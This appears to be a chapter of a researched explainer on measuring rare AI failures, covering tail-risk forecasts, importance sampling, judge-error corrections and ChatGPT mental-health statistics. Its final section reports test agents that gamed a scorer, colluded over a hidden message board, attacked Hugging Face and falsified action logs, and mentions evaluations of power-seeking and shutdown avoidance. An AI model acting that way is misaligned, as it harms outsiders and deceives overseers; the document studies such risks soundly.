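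Testing each query only once can miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to get round their safety training. They first collected one answer to each request by always taking the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

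| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one request at first, and to 56 after 10,000 tries at each. (An automated judge scored the answers, and over so many tries even rare false alarms would inflate the last column.)

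A tester can estimate an elicitation probability by counting harmful answers in a large sample, but 100 answers per query reveal little about probabilities far below 1 in 100. For one exact answer, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Suppose a harmful sentence has ten tokens, and the model gives each one a 10% probability given the tokens before it. The sentence then has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. A tester would need about 10 billion samples to see it once, but can calculate its probability from a single run of the model.

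In this way Jones and colleagues can measure the danger of queries that have never produced a harmful answer. But the same harmful instructions can have many wordings, and the calculation covers only one. So they also measured the probability of a key word within the sentence, given the words before it. In a smaller experiment they sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the key word anywhere.

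### Extending the tail

Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one query in n has an elicitation probability at least that high. In a deployment of n queries, the most dangerous query will usually have an elicitation probability near Q(n). A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but a developer who expects a million queries needs to know Q(1,000,000).

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and heatwaves, offers a way to get from one to the other. The average of many independent values tends towards a bell curve, almost whatever distribution the values came from. The largest of many independent values also tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the relevant shape is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. They apply it to a score calculated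 from the elicitation probability p,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. A plot of ln S against the score is therefore roughly a straight line. To fit it, Jones and colleagues rank the test queries by score and draw the best line through the ten highest. They then extend the line to S = 1/n to read off the score, and so the elicitation probability, that they expect in a deployment of n queries.

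On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the highest score. Since −ln p = e^(−ψ), it also multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 2/3:

| Queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query |
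|---|---|---|
| 100 (in the test) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (in the test) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 45% |

With one answer per query, the test would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. Yet the worst query in a billion is forecast to get a harmful answer almost half the time.

The forecast is sensitive to chance. If the most dangerous query in the test had reached only 1 in 100,000, the exponent would have been 5 instead of 6, and the forecast for a million queries would have been 0.13% instead of 6.5%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem but does not remove it.

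The choice of the Gumbel shape is also partly a guess. Jones and colleagues support it with an analogy to how language models improve predictably with more training, and with plots in which many of the highest scores lie close to a line. The theory describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, so it cannot guarantee that the ten highest scores out of 1,000 are far enough into the tail for the theory to apply.

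### How accurate the forecasts were

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed deployments small enough to measure in full. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant.

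A second set of tests used multiple-choice questions to see whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer uses to give a model a role such as medical or sales assistant. They generated about 100,000 of these prompts.

For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and extended that. This "log-normal" baseline depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are the great majority. The table converts the average errors, which Jones and colleagues give in powers of ten, into factors:

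| Forecast | Typical error, ten highest scores | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability that any one query produces a particular harmful sentence | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries that produce the key word with more than a set probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in the whole deployment | 19 times | 330 times |
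| Highest probability of a misaligned choice under any system prompt | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Share of system prompts under which the model prefers the misaligned choice | 11 times | 12,500 times |

Small risks add up over many queries, even if no single query is dangerous, so a forecast of the chance of at least one harmful sentence is needed. For this forecast, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by reusing some queries.

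An error by a factor of 47 is large, though many of the probabilities were so small that it made little practical difference. The forecasts of the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The typical error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000.

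The smaller experiment with whole answers is closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, and their forecast for the most dangerous query was typically off by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an error of about a factor of 3. Part of this accuracy comes from the set-up, since 100 sampled answers cannot measure a probability between zero and 1%, which leaves less room for huge errors. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the simulated deployment, the forecast predicted this three times out of four.

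### What the forecast takes for granted

These simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. In another of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Nobody has checked a forecast at a billion queries, so the method's accuracy at that scale is unknown.

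The forecast also requires the test queries to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool. They suggest that developers could take test queries from past conversations or a small beta test, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

The forecast can be wrong even when the queries come from the right distribution, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from very small to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they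 extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts. Chance alone makes the forecast slightly too high on average, because the highest test scores are usually rarer than their ranks suggest. If the tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast may be too high or too low, depending on which way it bends. The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of query that is missing from the test, because this always lowers the forecast.

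Suppose that, in the worked example, one query in 100,000 uses a trick that gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of not including the trick, and the other queries give no information about it. The forecast for a million queries would still be 6.5%, but about ten of those queries would use the trick, each with a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer. Importance sampling has the same weakness when the tester overlooks a whole kind of crash.

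Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until the forecast works. They repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test and a larger simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. At first the training improved the forecast partly by making the model worse, raising its highest probability of leaking the password from about 11% to more than 50%. When they allowed only adjustments that would lower a query's risk, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60 and the model leaked far less. But they tested this version only on new examples of the kinds of query used in training, so the result offers no assurance about tricks that nobody has thought of.

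Finally, someone must specify the behaviour in advance, precisely enough to calculate its probability. Jones and colleagues could forecast the chance that a model would produce a particular sentence or key word. Developers cannot forecast a behaviour they have not thought of this way, because they have no score to extrapolate.

Jones and colleagues list several improvements, including checking how well the line fits each time, estimating whether the test reaches the real tail, and giving each forecast a margin of error. They also suggest that the developer continue forecasting during deployment, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using the line to predict how much longer the model could run at low risk. This resembles Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon for vehicle fleets. After a million queries from actual users, a forecast for the next ten million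 extends the line by a factor of only ten. The scores would reflect a gradual change in what users ask, but they would give no warning of a new trick that works the first time.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests how well past conversations represent future ones. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then labels each replacement for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across several GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates measured after release.

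In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made their largest error for GPT-5.4 on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, particularly in the tools the model could use. Without those differences, the largest error from changes in what users typed would have been a factor of about 2.5.

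This is encouraging evidence that recent conversations can stand in for future ones, at least for misbehaviour common enough to count. The evidence covers only users who let OpenAI use their data, and excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files. Overall, the method was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, because many rates hardly changed. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

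Replaying conversations can reveal misbehaviour that nobody specified in advance, which Jones and colleagues' forecast cannot. An automated review of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But the method counts failures, so it can miss very rare ones. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times a day.

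A developer could combine the two methods by using real conversations as the test queries for an extreme-value forecast. The test would be more representative, and the forecast could estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures. However, the developer would need elicitation probabilities for whole answers, which take a lot of compute to measure by repeated sampling.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

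Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, which makes failures more common during testing and then gives each one less weight. They adjust a model's internal calculations to make a version that is more likely to give harmful answers. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. With 500 samples, they can estimate the probability of a harmful answer when it is around 1 in 10,000. The same number of ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

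In the researchers' tests, this method gave the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewordings of a request can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so the figure for one wording is a poor guide to others. They then used extreme-value theory to predict the risk from untested requests. Their method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems usually don't have.

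Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier studied a simpler version of the problem in which they could check the answers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a model produce one chosen token. They always took the most probable next token, so each input had only one possible output. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as English words or pieces of computer code. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers.

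Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source to find the true probabilities. They selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. (A token at the bottom of that range would have appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion, so even some of the "true" values are rough.)

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that tend to make the chosen output more likely. The second starts from an input and changes one token at a time, gradually moving towards inputs that make the chosen output more likely. The second method can find combinations of tokens that raise the output's probability only when they appear together.

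The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, do not need to find an input that produces the output. The simpler one records how far the chosen token's score falls below the winning token's score, fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates how often the gap should fall to zero. The other records the model's internal state just before it produces a token and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 real runs, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of these that give the chosen token.

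Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the formula punishes false reassurance more than false alarm. Both importance-sampling methods did best. The method of recombined states came next, and the bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The first importance-sampling method worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

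Wu and Hilton still think the approach that did worse is worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a chosen code, yet the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. They suggest that a similar problem could arise with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

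Later work has confirmed both weaknesses. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. The methods based on internal states mostly overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts of those states may still depend on each other. The paper proposes a different scoring formula and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, as subset simulation does for car crashes.

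In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce an extremely long answer. They needed access only to the models' answers. They drew random prompts, kept those that produced the longest answers and tried variations on them, then repeated this with a higher length threshold each time. As few as 200 answers were enough for an estimate.

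To calculate a probability, Eshra and colleagues had to define exactly how likely each prompt was. They used a separate language model to convert random numbers into strings of tokens. Changing that model changed the estimates substantially. They therefore offer their figures for comparing models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as estimates of how often real users would see such answers.

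## Counting harmful replies in a chatbot

Checking a forecast of chatbot misbehaviour requires counting the misbehaviour after release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for some of the most serious cases, in which users may be psychotic, suicidal or unhealthily attached to the chatbot. According to OpenAI, an update to ChatGPT's default model reduced undesired replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%.

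### OpenAI's figures

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with this work, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the chatbot's. OpenAI estimated the update's effect in live traffic, asked clinicians to rate more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, and had language models grade replies in over 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind.

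| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in undesired replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Drop in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies on hard tests, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
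| Acceptable replies on hard tests, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

(For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other comparisons are with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians' ratings are therefore not a direct check on the drop in live traffic. OpenAI also reported that drop without giving the rate before or after it. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so outsiders cannot calculate how many bad replies remained.

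OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the hard tests use cases that existing models had not handled well, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Choosing cases this way favours a new model. If two models are equally good but fail in different conversations, a test built from one model's failures will make the other look much better.

### What a crash supplies

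A harmful reply is easier to overlook than a car crash. A crash damages vehicles and may set off airbags or bring the police, while a harmful reply is a few lines in a log that may look like any others. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how much danger she was in. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" on her laptop.

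Outsiders who want to count a chatbot's failures have no equivalent of police crash records. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, created more than a dozen test accounts and found that the teen version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on topics such as self-harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Either way, a test with so few accounts can show that a failure exists but not how common it is.

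Investigators can usually connect a collision to its injuries because they happen almost at once, but emotional reliance on a chatbot may build up over months, while the user is also dealing with illness or unemployment. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides in 2025 to long ChatGPT conversations, and adds that these associations do not establish the cause. NPR calculates that 0.15% of 900 million weekly users is more than 1.35 million people. In a group that large and vulnerable, some people would die whatever the chatbot said, and good replies may have saved others. A count of deaths cannot separate these effects without a comparison group of similar people who did not use the chatbot.

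Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because police record crashes and officials estimate traffic. Nobody keeps a similar record of how often friends or therapists respond badly to someone in crisis, so *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) calls for comparing models with human experts. It also shows that a general medical test can contain too few of the worst cases to reveal much about them. Of the 5,000 conversations in one such test, HealthBench, 332 concerned mental health, and only about 15 of those involved a suicidal crisis and 3 involved psychosis. A model that handled all three psychosis cases well could still have a failure rate as high as 63% on such cases, at 95% confidence.

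### Messages, conversations and users

For cars, people generally agree to count crashes per mile. For chatbots there is no agreed unit of exposure, and the choice can change the result completely. Suppose a million people have five million conversations with a chatbot in a week and receive 40 million replies, of which 400 are harmful:

| Failure rate | 400 people receive one harmful reply each | 10 people receive all 400, in 20 long conversations |
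|---|---|---|
| Per reply | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Per conversation | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Per user | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100,000 |

The rate per user is 40 times lower in the concentrated case, although those ten people may be in far more danger than anyone in the other case. The rate per reply is the same in both cases. It would also halve if people asked the chatbot another 40 million harmless homework questions, even though just as many people would come to harm.

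The share of users affected also depends on the length of time measured. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that a request may look innocent until someone connects it with an earlier message, sometimes from a separate conversation. A judge who sees only the latest exchange will miss the danger. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. If risk carries over between conversations, even whole conversations are not independent trials. The safest unit to count would be a person's entire history with the chatbot, but that leaves far fewer trials, and each could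 take a judge days to read.

### A judge that is almost always right

Clinicians cannot read hundreds of millions of conversations, so a company needs an automated judge to find the bad ones. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a harmful reply. The judge catches 90% of these, and it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. In 10 million conversations it would produce these flags:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
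|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct, and the share of conversations flagged is about 100 times the true failure rate. OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote, comparing it to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

The problem also affects OpenAI's estimates of how many people are in distress. A system that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would report signs of psychosis in 0.01% of messages even if no message contained them. OpenAI has not published its system's error rates or any correction for them, and it warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

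### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening. Let r be the true failure rate, c the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. The share of all replies that it flags is then

p = cr + f(1 − r).

Solving for r gives

r = (p − f) / (c − f).

In the example, p is 0.00100899, and the formula correctly returns (0.00100899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 1 in 100,000. But it does so only because we knew f exactly. The table shows the answer for slightly different values:

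| Assumed false-flag rate f | Corrected failures per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.090% | 12.1 |
| 0.099% | 2.1 |
| 0.100% | 1.0 |
| 0.101% | −0.1 |
| 0.110% | −10.1 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in f makes the answer twelve times too high or turns it negative. The catch rate matters much less. If we assumed the judge caught 80% of failures instead of 90%, the answer would rise only to 1.1.

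Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that act as judges. They estimate c and f from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled as well. Rewritten for failures, their formula for the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c − f)²,

where n is the number of conversations judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful ones in the calibration set. With 10 million judged conversations, 10,000 harmless examples and 100 harmful ones, the three terms in the square brackets are about 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹³. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from f. The standard error is about 35 failures per 100,000 conversations, 35 times the rate we are trying to measure.

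To get the corrected rate to within 50%, people would have to label about 190 million harmless conversations. Even if they knew the false-flag rate f exactly, the number of flags would vary by chance by about 100, which is more than the 90 correct flags. A judge that wrongly flags none of 1,000 harmless conversations in a check could still, by the rule of three, have a false-flag rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 false flags in 10 million conversations.

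The correction works much better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar comments, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. In the calibration set, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. These results put f between about 0.7% and 9%. That uncertainty is tolerable if a large share of pairs are similar, but it is far too large for estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

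### Other uses of human labels

A company could also skip the judge and have people label the same number of replies, chosen at random. Lee and colleagues calculate when each approach is more precise. If a judge is right 95% of the time on both good and bad replies, it helps only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. A judge that is right 99.9% of the time helps only above about 0.1%. For rarer failures the human sample is more precise, though 10,000 labeled replies would probably include no failures, leaving an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate.

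Newer methods start from the human labels and use the judge only to adjust them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with more efficient methods of this kind. One of them, PPI++, multiplies the judge's adjustment by a weight that is smaller when the judge is less informative. The formula in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) would set that weight at about 0.009 in the chatbot example, so PPI++ would avoid absurd answers by giving the judge almost no weight.

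All of these methods still need human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions. The judge flagged no failures in one batch, but the study concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people have independently checked the judge. The judge caught about a fifth of the known error patterns, but the correction formula needs the share of individual turns it catches. A mismatch in units can therefore make the correction wrong, as well as the original count.

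### Sending the flags to clinicians

A more practical approach is to have clinicians read only the flagged conversations. In the example, they would read about 10,090 conversations instead of 10 million. If they made no mistakes, they would discard the false flags and find the 90 real failures without needing to know f.

They would not find the ten failures that the judge missed, which are scattered among almost 10 million unflagged conversations. Reading 10,000 of those conversations would almost certainly turn up nothing, and by the rule of three there could still be 3,000 missed failures. Testers can measure the catch rate on failures they have written or collected, but the judge may detect those more easily than the real ones it misses.

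The clinicians would also have to be very consistent. If they mistook 1% of the 10,000 harmless conversations for failures, they would add 100 false failures to the 90 real ones. In OpenAI's review, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Those were difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher, but a judge will flag many difficult cases too.

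Part of that agreement may also be due to chance. If two clinicians each marked a random 20% of replies as undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI did not report how far the agreement exceeded chance.

The failure rate depends on how the company settles disagreements. Suppose two clinicians rate 100 replies and agree on 75 of them, calling 15 bad and 60 good. If a reply counts as a failure only when both clinicians call it bad, the failure rate is 15%. If one clinician is enough, it is 40%.

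Lee and colleagues assume that people have already resolved such disagreements. Newer tests try to resolve them. For *K-Bench* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, clinicians rated transcripts independently and then reached a consensus, which the researchers used to calibrate an automated judge. For OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, two specialists wrote grading criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. These procedures make scores reproducible, but another panel with different professional views might judge the same replies differently.

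### Comparing two versions

A judge does not have to be perfect to show that one version is better than another. If it makes the same errors on both, the difference between their flag rates is

p₁ − p₂ = (c − f)(r₁ − r₂).

If a judge's error rates stay the same, its errors only shrink the measured difference between two failure rates. On OpenAI's hard mental-health test, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%. If the judge caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of good replies, the true rates would be 80% and about 4%, a larger drop than the one measured.

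This reply to the problem of judge error works well when failures are common in the test, but much less well in live traffic. Suppose the true failure rate in the 10 million conversations falls by 65%. Correct flags drop from 90 to about 32, but the 10,000 false flags remain, so the total falls by only 0.6%, a change that chance could easily hide.

The judge must also make errors at the same rates on both versions. Suppose the new version expresses more sympathy and mentions a crisis line more often, and the judge wrongly flags such replies less often. If f falls from 0.1% to 0.035%, total flags fall by 64%, even if the new version gives just as many harmful replies. This is of some concern at OpenAI because it uses the same written guidelines to train and measure its models. The clinicians' ratings are separate evidence that replies improved, at least compared with GPT-4o. The improvement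 is therefore probably real, but its size in live traffic depends on error rates that OpenAI has not published.

Unequal judge errors can reverse a comparison between two language models, as Fiedler found when he tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but a model acting as judge scored it 12.7 points lower, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Correcting both scores with the same estimates of judge error widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model, although even then the methods he tested either gave very wide intervals or overstated Gemma's lead.

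The test must also stay the same. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the versions OpenAI had compared in October. On emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 scored 69% instead of 51%. The October version scored 99%, so it still led, but by 30 points instead of 47. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what these tests contain.

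The same document shows that small changes are hard to confirm in live traffic. On the hard mental-health test, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88%, down from 94% for the October version. In a trial with real users, it seemed slightly better than the October version, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in that result because undesired replies were rare and the trial was small.

Later results also suggest that newer models handle difficult conversations much better. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London also found newer models safer, as did separate research at the non-profit laboratory Transluce. These tests do not measure how often real users receive harmful replies.

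After the October 2025 report, the technology newsletter Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months or a year, to show whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI's May 2026 update contains no such figures. It reports that safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The increase could have been from 60% to 90% or from 6% to 9%.

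## When test results do not carry over to use: AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Its tools let it do damage directly, while a chatbot can only give a bad reply. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and a British government institute both reported that agents had attacked outsiders during tests. The counts in their reports are hard to turn into a failure rate for ordinary use, because the agents influenced one another and worked without the usual safeguards.

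### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit known software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research.

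The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks had no legitimate solution. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that every model the company had tried had failed 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. To get credit anyway, the agents tried to find out how the automated scorer worked, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to get past.

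The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents we count:

| Agents counted | Share that joined |
|---|---|
| All those launched, if there were 30,000 | about 2% |
| Those that used the message board | about 58% |
| Those active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | over 90% |

None of these is a general failure rate for the model. The first depends on how many agents had impossible tasks and happened to find the board. The last describes agents that had already spent hours in a group devoted largely to cheating.

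The agents also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, the model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A failure rate therefore applies to the combination of model, instructions, tools and monitoring, not to the model alone.

No one noticed the failures promptly either. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages in late May, but the company connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, and all of these entries were small and obvious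 trials.

Those transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to read them. Copies of the same model had produced about 5% of the activity under investigation. The investigators found that it made errors and judged other agents' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

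### What 1,200 copies are worth

Repeated runs of the same model can be nearly independent trials, as when strangers ask it unrelated questions in separate conversations. Trials become correlated when copies of the model face the same problem, share equipment or communicate, and in July the copies did all three.

The correlation r measures how much one copy's behaviour reveals about another's. Suppose copies misbehave 10% of the time on average. If they are independent, learning that one has misbehaved leaves the chance for any other at 10%, and r is 0. If it raises that chance to 55%, then

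r = (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5.

The average of n independent trials has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance of a single trial. If every pair of trials has correlation r, the variance of the average is v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would measure the failure rate equally well:

effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 1,200 copies and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,200/600.5, or about two.

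| Correlation between copies | Effective sample from 1,200 copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 546 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

The effective sample never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between copies, however many copies a tester adds. At a correlation of 0.5, even 12 million copies count as no more than two trials. Separating the copies helps much more. If the tester puts the 1,200 copies into 120 isolated groups of ten, and the correlation exists only within each group, each group counts as about 1.8 trials and the whole test counts as about 218.

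Neither report estimates r, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The formula describes how precisely a test measures a failure rate, but after a test with no failures, the upper bound on that rate depends on how failures cluster as well as on r.

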